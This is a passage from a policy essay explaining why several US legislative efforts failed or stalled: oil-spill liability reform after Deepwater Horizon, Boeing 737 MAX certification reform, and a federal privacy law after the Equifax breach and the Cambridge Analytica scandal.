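The local economy can explain this difference, but party cannot, since Republicans dominated both states for most of the period. The comparison also shows that economic dependence doesn't always favour weaker rules. Hotels and fishing fleets have structural power too, and politicians protect them from oil where they matter more to the economy than oil does.

### Other reasons the bill failed

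The local economy explains the positions of Landrieu and Begich well. It explains those of the Republicans less well, because Reid could not win over even Republicans from states without offshore oil, such as Maine and Massachusetts. The intense-minority explanation of the 2013 background-check vote had the same weakness.

The Senate's failed climate bill may be part of the answer. Its sponsors had hoped to attract Republicans by allowing more offshore drilling, but the blowout made that bargain much harder. By July 22 they had given up. "We don't have one Republican vote," said John Kerry, the lead sponsor, in MPR News' *Senate Dems abandon comprehensive energy bill* (2010). Some of the climate bill's energy measures then went into the spill bill, which gave opponents more to object to. But Republicans had blocked Menendez's bill in May, when it dealt only with liability, so removing the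 energy measures would probably not have been enough to get the spill bill passed.

The November midterm elections made a deal harder to reach that fall, as the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Democrats shelve oil spill legislation until fall* predicted when Reid postponed the vote. But an approaching election does not always stop a bill. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, less than three months before a midterm.

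BP stopped the flow of oil on July 15 and began pumping mud into the well on August 3, the day Reid shelved his bill. With no more live video of oil pouring into the sea, senators had less reason to fear voters' anger. Downs's account of fading attention fits this last stage, but it doesn't explain why the Senate failed to pass a higher cap in May and June, when oil was still flowing and the public was paying close attention.

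BP's compensation fund may have mattered more. On June 16, under pressure from Obama, the company agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims, more than 260 times the liability cap. The conservative site RedState used the fund as an argument against Reid's bill in *Reid Back to the Drawing Board for Energy Bill* (2010). Once fishermen could expect payment from BP, the cap no longer seemed to hurt any identifiable group. It would matter only in the next spill, especially one caused by a company too small to make such an offer, and nobody knew who those victims would be. The fund is a good explanation for why liability lost its urgency, but it does not explain why senators also let the safety provisions die.

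The oil industry's importance to regional economies best explains the opposition of oil-state Democrats and the campaign against the moratorium. Party conflict explains more of the votes against the bill, and BP's fund and the sealing of the well made it politically easier to oppose the bill.

### Offshore law since the spill

The main law Congress passed was the RESTORE Act of July 2012. It sent 80 percent of the spill's Clean Water Act civil penalties to the five Gulf states for environmental and economic recovery. BP owed $5.5 billion of those penalties, so the states were due $4.4 billion from BP alone. Senators from both parties supported the plan, which passed as part of a transport bill. The act gave the Gulf money, set no rules for drilling and threatened no jobs, so it faced none of the obstacles that had stopped the CLEAR Act.

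By December 2026, Congress had neither removed the liability cap nor passed a drilling-safety law in response to the spill. The Interior Department issued new safety rules instead, including a 2016 rule on well control that the next administration loosened. The department also raised the cap to about $134 million in 2014 and $168 million in 2023, but only to keep up with inflation. The 2023 figure is worth roughly what $75 million was worth in 1990, and it is less than 1 percent of the fund BP set up.

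Louisiana has sometimes sided against oil companies over liability. Common Dreams' *Big Oil Immunity Bill* reports that a jury in Plaquemines Parish, on the Louisiana coast, ordered Chevron and two other companies to pay $744 million for damaging wetlands. The companies appealed, and in 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that such cases could move to federal court. A jury deciding who should pay for past damage may worry less about future drilling than a senator does. In April 2026, Republicans in Congress introduced bills to shield oil companies from liability for climate change, according to the Center for Climate Integrity's *Republican lawmakers introduce bills to put Big Oil above the law* (2026).

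Congress has found it much easier to expand drilling. The budget law that Trump signed in July 2025 requires at least 30 lease sales in the Gulf over about 15 years and raises the cap on the Gulf states' share of the revenue. Because lease sales bring in federal money, Republicans could include them in a reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. It passed by 51 votes to 50, while a bill to make the wells on those leases safer would normally need 60 votes.

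## The 737 MAX crashes and aircraft certification by the manufacturer

On October 29, 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff. Less than five months later, another 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, new flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. Boeing employees had approved much of the aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

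Congress responded to the crashes with a law in December 2020. The law tightened the rules for certification by manufacturers but kept the practice, largely because the FAA could not certify airliners without the manufacturers' engineers.

### How manufacturers approve their own aircraft

The FAA must approve an airliner's design, and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before it can carry passengers. Under delegated certification, a manufacturer's employees give some of these approvals on the regulator's behalf. The United States has allowed some form of this since the 1920s. In 2003 Congress told the FAA to develop a way to certify whole design organisations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers*. The agency created the Organization Designation Authorization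 (ODA) programme in 2005, and Boeing joined in 2009.

A company in the programme sets up a unit of employees who act for the FAA. The Department of Transportation told Congress that the FAA decides at the start of a project which approvals to keep, taking into account how well the unit understands the rules and whether the design contains anything novel. The company's designers produce evidence that a part meets the safety standards, and a unit member checks it and can sign for the government. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a 2024 report by an expert panel, explains that members are legally distinct from the company when they do this and must act independently of it, but the company still pays them.

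*Aviation Safety* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that individuals and organisations outside the FAA performed 90 percent of certification activities, which freed FAA staff for the most safety-critical work. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87 percent of the MAX's certification, including the plans that covered the new software, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. These percentages can mislead, because a seat fitting and a flight-control system count equally. Delegating 90 percent of the work may be safe if the FAA keeps the most safety-critical work for itself.

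The FAA also has to supervise the work it delegates. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reported that the FAA's Boeing office had 47 staff, while about 1,500 Boeing employees acted on the agency's behalf. Of the 47, 25 were engineers and technical project managers, or one for every 60 of those Boeing employees. Before the crashes, the inspector general had warned in the audit *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* that the agency had no thorough way to work out how many people this oversight needed.

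### How the FAA missed the danger

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted further forward on the wing, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which could move part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS made the MAX feel like the older model, so airlines could move their pilots to it without simulator training.

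When Boeing introduced the 737 MAX to FAA officials in May 2012, it mentioned MCAS in two lines across 482 slides, describing it as a minor modification that worked only at higher speeds (Insurance Journal (2020)). The FAA first kept approval of MCAS because the system was new, then delegated it to Boeing's unit once it felt confident in the unit's expertise. In 2016 Boeing changed MCAS to work across a much wider range of speeds and to move the tail further.

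The FAA's test pilots knew about this change, but according to AIN (2020), key certification engineers and the officials who set the level of pilot training did not. Boeing had not rated an MCAS failure as catastrophic in its safety analysis, so its engineers let the system rely on a single sensor. The formal risk assessments reached the FAA in November 2016 and January 2017, more than four years into a five-year process. FAA managers said this timing was not unusual. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017.

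On the Lion Air flight, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. Nine days later, the FAA told airlines to remind pilots of the standard emergency procedure. Gates reports that the FAA did not begin asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS until January 2019. Its engineers then concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood the system from Boeing's safety assessment. Their report was still with FAA managers when the second aircraft crashed, and the managers never finished it because they considered it "overtaken by events".

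Some people blamed the pilots, and prosecutors charged one Boeing employee, but the official inquiries found wider failures. A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* treated this as the most damning fact, because a process that can approve such an aircraft must be faulty.

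It is less clear how much of the fault lay with delegation. The FAA relied on Boeing to say which changes from the older 737 were significant, and Boeing did not include MCAS. The FAA might have made the same mistake if it had kept every approval but worked from the same description. But delegation meant that the people best placed to notice the problem worked for a company in a hurry to compete with Airbus. Boeing's own audits in 2013 and 2014 recorded employees' concerns about undue pressure, and JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the House report's main themes.

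### The cost of ending delegation

President Trump signed a law directing the FAA to make full use of delegation three weeks before the first crash. Manufacturers wanted this, and Boeing's head of engineering for commercial aircraft thanked the agency for delegating more, according to AVweb's *FAA Doesnt Do Most Aircraft Certification Work*. AIN (2019) reported that by March 2019 at least one lawmaker was promising to overhaul the system. At a hearing that month, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, complained that the FAA had put "the fox in charge of the henhouse".

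The main reply came from Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, who estimated that doing without the ODA programme would take roughly 10,000 more employees and about $1.8 billion (Senate Commerce Committee, *The State of Airline Safety*, 2023). The FAA then had several hundred certification engineers, according to BloombergQuint's *Senators Zero In on Boeing Safety Feature Linked to Twin Crashes*. Elwell was defending his agency's programme and did not explain how it had reached the estimate, but even if the estimate were several times too high, ending delegation would still require a huge expansion of the FAA's workforce.

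Hiring engineers to prevent another such failure would have been much harder than funding the work. The grounding of the MAX cost Boeing about $20 billion, so a country that wanted to spend $1.8 billion on prevention could have found the money. But most engineers who understand modern flight controls work for the companies that build them, and the people who know best how a particular system might fail are often its designers. According to AirInsight, a later Senate whistleblower report found that the FAA at times lacked the ability to certify complex systems at all.

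Louisiana depended on the oil industry for jobs, whereas the FAA depended on Boeing for the knowledge it needed to regulate Boeing. The company did not have to lobby for this advantage, though it did lobby. Congress, which had even less technical expertise of its own, could hardly tell which approvals the agency might safely take back. (Governments have a similar problem with AI companies, which do much of the testing of their own models.)

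But Elwell's figures are an argument against only the most extreme proposal, ending delegation, which was never a serious option. They imply a cost of about $180,000 per employee, so doubling the 47-person office that oversaw Boeing would have cost around $8.5 million. This was affordable and would have halved the number of Boeing employees per FAA specialist, even if recruiting the right people took years. The FAA could also have kept responsibility for approving every system able to take control from the pilots.

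### The 2020 Act

President Trump signed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act on December 27, 2020, as part of a huge year-end spending bill. Members of both parties had worked on the act, and because it was included in the spending bill, it did not need a separate Senate vote. Its main provisions correspond closely to what had gone wrong with the MAX.

| What went wrong | What the Act required | What it kept |
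|---|---|---|
| Boeing played down MCAS | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including how systems that act without a pilot's command can fail | Manufacturers do most of the analysis |
| The FAA handed over MCAS without fully understanding it | The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical system | The FAA may delegate the approval afterwards |
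| Boeing managers put pressure on unit members | The FAA must approve new members, and interfering with their work brings penalties | Boeing selects, employs and pays them |
| Boeing's safety culture was weak | An expert panel must review it, and manufacturers must have a formal system for managing safety risks | The panel can only make recommendations |

The disclosure requirement was probably the most useful change, because the FAA had approved the MAX without knowing what MCAS could do. The protection for unit members was weaker, since a manager who has a say in an engineer's pay rises can influence the engineer without giving an improper order.

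Congress weakened another provision before it took effect. The Act barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Boeing had not yet finished certifying the smallest and largest versions of the MAX, which lacked one, and its chief executive had said that the company might cancel the largest. Congress exempted both that December, again in a spending bill, but required Boeing to make other safety improvements and fit them to MAX aircraft already in service. Supporters of the exemption argued that pilots would be safer with similar cockpits across the whole MAX family. This argument is reasonable, but it is similar to the one that had led Boeing to make the MAX feel like an older aircraft.

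### The expert panel and the door plug

The expert panel first met in March 2023, more than two years after the Act, and reported in February 2024. It had read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held more than 250 interviews. Its 27 findings describe more change in Boeing's formal structure than in its practices. Boeing had moved its ODA unit away from the design engineers, which left fewer opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. Some unit members said that, after raising concerns, they were given new assignments they had not asked for. Others still reported to their old supervisors despite the new structure.

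Boeing could not supply measurements showing whether its efforts to protect the unit had worked. FAA employees described cases in which their own managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and the unit members, without consulting them. In the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

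On January 5, 2024, while the review panel was finishing its work, a door plug covering an unused exit came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight (AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’*). Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing workers had removed the plug to allow a repair and put it back without the four bolts meant to hold it in place.

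The FAA had taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so its own inspectors had passed the aircraft that lost its door plug. A final inspection was unlikely to find bolts missing behind a cabin wall. The failure is strong evidence that Boeing's factory was badly run and that the FAA did not supervise it well. People often cite it as proof that Boeing should not certify its own aircraft, but it is much weaker evidence for that.

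The FAA then capped MAX production and put more inspectors in the factory. That October, the inspector general's audit *FAA Oversight of Boeing 737 and 787 Production* (2024) found that the agency still did not use data to choose what to inspect, could not tell whether Boeing was repeating violations, and had set no criteria for returning authority to the company.

The FAA has nevertheless returned Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's place in the ODA programme for three years. From September 29, Boeing and the agency issued the certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA (2025)). In July 2026 the agency let Boeing issue them for all new aircraft of both types, because inspectors had found comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and the FAA's (FAA (2026)). By then Boeing was building 47 MAX aircraft a month,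 according to American Machinist's *FAA Allowing Boeing to Certify 737s, 787s*.

Alternating weeks was a sensible test, since the same factory was building the same aircraft throughout. But the announcement gave no figures, and Boeing knew which weeks were its own. The comparison also covered only finished aircraft, so it could not show whether Boeing's unit would now catch a dangerous design like MCAS.

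### A captured regulator or a repaired one

The House report, written by Democratic staff, blamed the crashes partly on regulatory capture. Senate Commerce Committee staff, working for a Republican chairman, gave this view some support. They found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. The tests took place after the crashes, when the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again, and by then nobody could have thought MCAS was a minor modification. The agreements that overruled the FAA's own staff are also hard to explain by ignorance.

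Defenders of the system can point to its safety record. Elwell told senators that the risk of a fatal airline accident in the United States had fallen by 94 percent since 1997, and that one passenger had died in over 90 million flights in the previous ten years. He added that European regulators delegated even more than the FAA did. The FAA also kept the MAX grounded for 20 months and then withheld part of Boeing's authority for years, which a fully captured regulator probably would not have done.

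The record is less reassuring than it sounds because it leaves out both MAX crashes, which happened abroad. It also reflects the work of airlines, pilots and air traffic controllers, as well as certification. A short run of safe flights also cannot rule out a rare design fault. Elwell mentioned more than 50,000 MAX flights in North America without an MCAS malfunction. Worldwide, the MAX had crashed roughly once in every 300,000 flights, a terrible rate for a modern airliner. Even at that rate, the chance of 50,000 flights without a crash would be about 85 percent.

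So far, the evidence suggests that Congress did more to improve the information the FAA receives than to make Boeing's certification unit independent. If missing information was the main problem, the FAA should now make fewer mistakes, and some of them should be too strict. A captured agency would keep favouring Boeing even when its officials understood the risks.

To test whether delegation leads to more errors, the FAA could redo a random sample of delegated design approvals and compare the errors it finds with those in approvals it handled itself. It could also publish how often its managers overrule their own engineers, and how often those decisions favour the manufacturer. Boeing's pay records could show whether employees in its certification unit who refuse to sign an approval later earn less than colleagues who sign.

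## No federal privacy law after Equifax and Cambridge Analytica

On September 7, 2017, Equifax, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing and sells them to lenders, announced that hackers had stolen personal data on about 143 million Americans, a figure it later raised to about 147 million. In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge.

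Politicians in both parties called for a general privacy law, and by 2022 some of them had drafted a bill together. By December 2026 Congress had passed no such law. House leaders, first Democratic and then Republican, stopped the bills before they reached the floor, so the bills never faced the Senate's 60-vote threshold.

### The two scandals

Hackers broke into Equifax in May 2017 through a flaw in widely used web software. A fix had been available since March, but Equifax had not installed it on the affected system, a failure its former chief executive blamed on one employee. The hackers stayed for about two and a half months and took names, birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers. Unlike stolen credit cards, Social Security numbers are rarely replaced, so thieves could use the data for decades.

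Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy, obtained Facebook data through a personality quiz made by Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. About 270,000 people installed the quiz through Facebook, which at the time also let apps collect data on users' friends. Facebook estimated that the quiz gathered data on up to 87 million people. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing data to Cambridge Analytica. Facebook found out in 2015 and demanded that the data be deleted, but did not tell the people affected.

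Both scandals were sudden and widely reported, but the harm was hard to see, as it was after Three Mile Island. Few victims of either scandal could say what they had lost. Investigators have linked little fraud to the Equifax data, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft, which suggests that the purpose was spying. Nobody has shown that Cambridge Analytica changed many votes.

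### What followed

Congress's main response to the Equifax breach was to make credit freezes free. A freeze stops most lenders from seeing a person's credit record, which makes it harder for a thief to borrow in that person's name. Credit bureaus had often charged $5 to $10 for one. The change was part of the May 2018 law that also exempted most small banks from the Volcker Rule. Free freezes help people who know about them, but they don't make credit bureaus protect their data.

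Congress had already made it harder for consumers to sue. In July 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had finished a rule to stop financial companies from using contract clauses to keep customers out of class actions, in which many people sue together. On October 24, less than seven weeks after Equifax's announcement, the Senate voted 51 to 50 to cancel the rule under the Congressional Review Act. Equifax had attached such a clause to the free credit monitoring it offered after the breach, but dropped it after protests.

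In July 2019, Equifax agreed to pay between $575 million and $700 million, less than $5 per victim, to settle cases brought by federal agencies and most states. People who already had credit monitoring could claim $125 instead of more monitoring, but the settlement set aside only $31 million for these payments, enough to pay 248,000 people in full. So many applied that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, advised people to choose the monitoring.

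The same week, the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue and by far the largest privacy penalty any government had imposed. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It could demand so much from Facebook only because the company had already agreed, in a 2012 order, not to mislead users about privacy. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it put few limits on the data Facebook could collect. Both settlements required the companies to improve their practices, but neither bound any other company.

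California passed the strongest new law. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, was already funding a campaign to put a privacy law on the state's ballot when the Cambridge Analytica story broke. After the scandal, Facebook stopped funding the opposition. State legislators passed a milder version of his measure in June 2018, just in time for Mactaggart to withdraw it. The law lets Californians see and delete the data that companies hold on them, and tell companies not to sell it. In 2020 voters approved a second Mactaggart measure, which strengthened the law and created an agency to enforce it.

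A ballot measure avoids nearly all of a legislature's veto points, so even the threat of a ballot measure can push legislators to act on a bill. The federal government has no such procedure.

### The two disputes

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, was one of two issues that divided the parties. Most Republicans and business groups wanted one national standard. Without one, a company that serves customers in every state would have to follow many different laws, and people in states without a privacy law would have little protection. Many Democrats wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed. They pointed out that states had acted when Congress had not, and could respond faster to new technology.

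The other issue was whether to include a private right of action, which lets individuals, not just regulators, sue a company that breaks the law. Supporters doubted that regulators could enforce a general law alone. In 2019 the FTC had only about 40 employees working full time on privacy and data security. Businesses feared that lawyers would bring huge class actions over technical violations.

That fear had some basis. After certain data breaches, California's law lets people claim at least $100 each without proving a loss. If all 147 million victims of the Equifax breach had been able to claim that amount, the company would have owed $14.7 billion, more than four times its annual revenue. A law can avoid this by limiting people to the losses they can prove, but then someone whose Social Security number has been stolen and not yet misused might receive nothing.

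The bills proposed since 2021 show how far apart the parties were.

| Bill | Written by | Stronger state laws | Lawsuits by individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act, 2021 | Senate Democrats | Kept | Allowed |
| Control Our Data Act, 2021 (draft) | House Republicans | Overridden | Not allowed |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act, 2022 | Both parties | Mostly overridden | Allowed after two years, with limits |
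| American Privacy Rights Act, 2024 | Both parties | Mostly overridden | Allowed at once, with limits |
| SECURE Data Act, 2026 | House Republicans | Overridden | Not allowed |

The obvious bargain was for Democrats to accept preemption in return for strong protections and a limited right to sue. Cameron Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round*, argues that no general privacy bill has much chance without it. Kerry has promoted this bargain since 2020, so he is not a neutral judge, but both bipartisan bills adopted it and got further than most of their rivals.

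### The 2022 bill

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have gone far beyond requiring companies to get people's consent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022), companies could have collected only the data reasonably necessary to provide what a customer had asked for, or to serve one of 17 listed purposes. The bill would also have banned advertising targeted at people under 17, required large companies to assess the harm their algorithms might do, and let people use a single request to tell all registered data brokers (companies that trade in data they did not collect directly from consumers) to stop collecting their data.

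As a compromise, the bill would have let people sue, but only after they notified the FTC or their state's attorney general and, in some cases, gave the company a chance to fix the problem. It would also have preserved 16 categories of state law and certain named laws, such as the Illinois statute on fingerprints and other biometric data.

On July 20, 2022, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 53 to 2. According to Hunton Privacy Blog's *House Committee Passes Comprehensive Federal Privacy Legislation* (2022), members had just amended it to let individuals sue after two years instead of four and to let California's privacy agency enforce it. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to let states keep stronger protections, but the committee rejected it 48 to 8. The committee's *Roll Call Vote #137* (2022) lists Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, another California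 Democrat, as the only votes against the bill. The committee's five other California Democrats voted for it.

On September 1, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat who represented San Francisco, objected that the bill did not guarantee Californians the protections they already had. IAPP's *Pelosi opposes proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act* reported that she would not hold a vote on it in its current form. Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington State, the committee's senior Republican, replied that California should not dictate the rules for the rest of the country, according to Congressional Digest. The bill expired at the end of that Congress without a House floor vote.

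The bill would probably have passed the House if it had come to a vote. Kerry writes that influential California representatives had told him they would defy Pelosi in that case. But without her support, a vote was unlikely.

The bill would have had a harder time in the Senate. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, thought it had "major enforcement holes". One of her complaints concerned arbitration, a private process that many companies' terms of service require instead of a lawsuit. The bill protected only minors from such terms, so a company could have used its contracts to take away most adults' new right to sue. Pelosi's decision stopped the bill, but it might well have failed in Cantwell's committee anyway.

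### Why California's law made agreement harder

When Equifax announced its breach in 2017, no state had a general privacy law, so preemption would have taken relatively little protection away from consumers. California's law gave many companies a reason to want a federal statute, because they preferred one national rule to possibly fifty state ones. But it also meant that preemption could take protections away from Californians. An agency now existed to enforce the law, and state officials had helped create it. Californians for Consumer Privacy (2022), the group behind Mactaggart's ballot measures, reminded Pelosi in a letter that almost 9.4 million people had voted for the 2020 version. California Democrats also made up about a fifth of her party in the House.

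Californians probably would not have lost much. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* cites a comparison of 25 features of the federal bill and the state law, which found the bill stronger on 14, the state law stronger on two, and the rest roughly equal. The groups that made the comparison supported the bill, and a simple count gives minor and major features equal weight. But the federal bill clearly went further on at least two important points. California mostly let companies decide what data they needed, provided they disclosed it, and let individuals sue only over data breaches.

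The Californians had a better argument about the future. Their attorney general and nine others objected that the federal bill would set a ceiling on privacy rights rather than a floor, so states might have to wait for Congress if a new technology created a new danger. This was a reasonable fear, because Congress had not substantially updated its 1998 children's online privacy law in 24 years. Giving the FTC more power to write new rules might have eased that fear, as Brookings suggested.

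A preemptive federal law appeals to a state's representatives only if it is better than their own state's law, including any improvements the state is likely to make. In 2018 only California's representatives had to make that comparison. By June 2026, 22 states had privacy laws, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

The number of states with their own laws exaggerates the difficulty, though. Most of these laws follow a template weaker than the 2022 bill, so a strong federal law would still better protect the people they cover. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was willing to accept preemption if the federal law protected people at least as well as Colorado's did.

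The weaker state laws caused a different problem by giving business groups an alternative to the bipartisan bargain. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, recommended the approach of Texas and Virginia in *APRA Markup Cancelation Is an Opportunity to Get Privacy Right* (2024). The weaker laws reduced what Republicans needed to offer, even as the strong state laws raised the minimum Democrats would accept.

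### The cancelled session of 2024

Republicans won the House in November 2022, and McMorris Rodgers became chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee. In April 2024 she and Cantwell announced the American Privacy Rights Act. It met Cantwell's main objection by letting individuals sue immediately and limiting arbitration. IAPP's *Top takeaways from the draft American Privacy Rights Act* explains that companies could not have enforced arbitration clauses against minors, or against anyone who had suffered a substantial privacy harm, such as a financial loss of $10,000.

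These changes made the bill harder for Republicans to accept. Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on Cantwell's committee, opposed private lawsuits. Some Republicans also disliked a provision against discrimination in the use of personal data. McMorris Rodgers removed it to win them over, but many civil rights and consumer groups then withdrew their support. The 2022 bill had contained a similar provision, and 48 groups had asked Pelosi to let that bill go forward.

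The committee was due to vote on the bill on June 27, 2024. The evening before, the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the majority leader, Steve Scalise, met the committee's Republicans without McMorris Rodgers, according to press reports cited in IAPP's *American Privacy Rights Act markup canceled, next US House steps uncertain*. The session was called off shortly before it was due to start, according to The Hill's *Data privacy bill markup canceled after House leadership opposition*, and the bill never got another.

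Kerry rightly concludes that disputes over preemption and private lawsuits ended both bipartisan bills, but the two issues also made each other harder to resolve. The 2022 bill lost Pelosi's support over preemption, and Cantwell didn't support it because she thought its right to sue was too weak. Strengthening that right in the later bill won Cantwell's support but helped drive Republican leaders away.

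### A one-party bill

In February 2025 Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the committee's new Republican chair, set up an all-Republican working group on privacy. John Joyce of Pennsylvania, who led it, introduced the SECURE Data Act on April 22, 2026. The bill lets people delete their data and opt out of its sale, and requires companies to get their consent before using sensitive data. But a company may collect any data relevant to the purposes it discloses, so it can collect more by writing a broader privacy policy.

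The bill abandons the earlier bargain. It would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions and leave enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general. Guthrie and Joyce had both voted for the 2022 bill, which included a right to sue. They may have supported it only to keep negotiations going, but the Republicans' opening offer in 2026 was further from the Democrats' position than the deal Republicans on the committee had accepted in 2022.

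Views of the SECURE Data Act depend mostly on what people compare it with. *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that favours preemption, calls the bill a strong foundation for a national standard. In *America Needs a Strong Privacy Law. The SECURE Data Act Isn’t It*, EPIC, a privacy group that has wanted a federal law for almost 30 years, judges the bill worse than any privacy law it has evaluated. At a House hearing in June, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat and an author of the 2022 bill, objected that the new bill would stop Californians from deleting their data from every data broker in one step. Two Republicans also questioned whether people give meaningful consent online.

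Narrower bills have done slightly better. Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026) reports that members of Congress introduced 49 privacy proposals between January 2025 and September 2026, and that two became law. The Take It Down Act covers intimate images published without consent, and the Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act covers the sale of mortgage applicants' data. In June 2026 the House passed a bill on children's privacy and safety, after a deal between the parties on privacy and data brokers. But key senators opposed it because they thought it did too little to hold technology companies accountable, according to Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*.

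Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) reports that Pallone is in line to chair the House committee. A bill that overrides state laws on Republican terms now has little chance before 2029. A Democratic bill will also face obstacles, because most legislation still needs 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump can veto it (Rijo, 2026, *Democrats win Congress*). The parties now disagree in similar ways about state laws on AI.

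### Whether legislators understood the technology

A popular explanation for the lack of a federal privacy law is that members of Congress do not understand technology. Many people formed that impression on April 10 and 11, 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, answered questions from nearly 100 senators and representatives over about ten hours. Orrin Hatch, an 84-year-old Republican from Utah, asked how Facebook could sustain its business if users did not pay. "Senator, we run ads," Zuckerberg replied. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked about "emailing" within WhatsApp, a messaging service.

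These moments are weaker evidence than they look. Shortly before his question, Hatch had said that websites make money by using people's data for advertising, so he almost certainly knew the answer. That December, Schatz introduced a privacy bill that would have stopped companies from using data to benefit themselves at their users' expense. Legal scholars had developed this idea from the duties doctors and lawyers owe their clients.

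Other members asked good questions. Pallone asked Zuckerberg to commit to changing Facebook's default settings to collect as little data as possible, and Zuckerberg said the issue was too complex for a yes-or-no answer. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, got him to acknowledge that Facebook collected data on people who had never joined. But the time limits, five minutes for each senator and four for each representative, made it hard to press him.

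Congress's own institutions provide better evidence for an expertise gap. From the early 1970s, the Office of Technology Assessment wrote detailed studies for members, including one on computerised records and privacy in 1986. It had about 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year. The new Republican majority stopped funding it in 1995 as part of wider cuts. In June 2018, two months after the Zuckerberg hearings, the House voted against reviving it.

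House committees lost more than a third of their staff in 1995, and their staffing has never fully recovered. Congress's audit office, the GAO, shrank from about 5,000 employees in the early 1990s to about 3,000, although it set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. In a 2017 survey by the non-profit Congressional Management Foundation, 81 percent of senior congressional staff said access to good nonpartisan expertise was very important, but only 24 percent were very satisfied with their access.

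Congress therefore had less expertise than it needed, but the people who wrote the 2022 bill understood the internet. The bill distinguished 16 kinds of sensitive data, set separate duties for data brokers and the largest companies, and covered tracking across websites. Its opponents understood the bill too. Pelosi objected to overriding California's law, Cantwell to weak enforcement, and Cruz to private lawsuits, and none of them needed more technical knowledge to decide.

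In 2019, Kerry sorted the issues in privacy legislation by their complexity and how much people disagreed about them. He put preemption and private lawsuits among the "endgame" issues, for which workable legal language already existed and only a political choice remained. Technical advisers can explain what a choice would do, but a Speaker still has to decide whether to put her own state's law ahead of a national one.

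Twenty-two states passed general privacy laws, even though most state legislatures have part-time members and far fewer staff than Congress. These states did not have to decide whether to preempt stronger state laws, and nearly all avoided the dispute over lawsuits by leaving enforcement to state officials. The comparison is imperfect, since a state can copy its neighbour's law, but it suggests that a lack of expertise explains little of why Congress passed nothing.

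When the Cambridge Analytica story broke, Congress had no privacy bill that both parties were ready to support, and it took more than four years to produce one. A well-staffed technology office might have shortened the delay by setting out the options while the public was still angry. However, the Obama administration had already published privacy principles in 2012 and a draft bill in 2015, and neither had won enough support in Congress.

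Lack of expertise probably also affects the content of laws that do pass. Reuters reported in 2021 that an Amazon lobbyist had supplied the first draft of Virginia's privacy law, which became the model for most of the state laws that followed. The SECURE Data Act borrows heavily from those laws, including the rule that lets companies set their own limits on the data they collect.

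## How blame is moved from an industry to individuals

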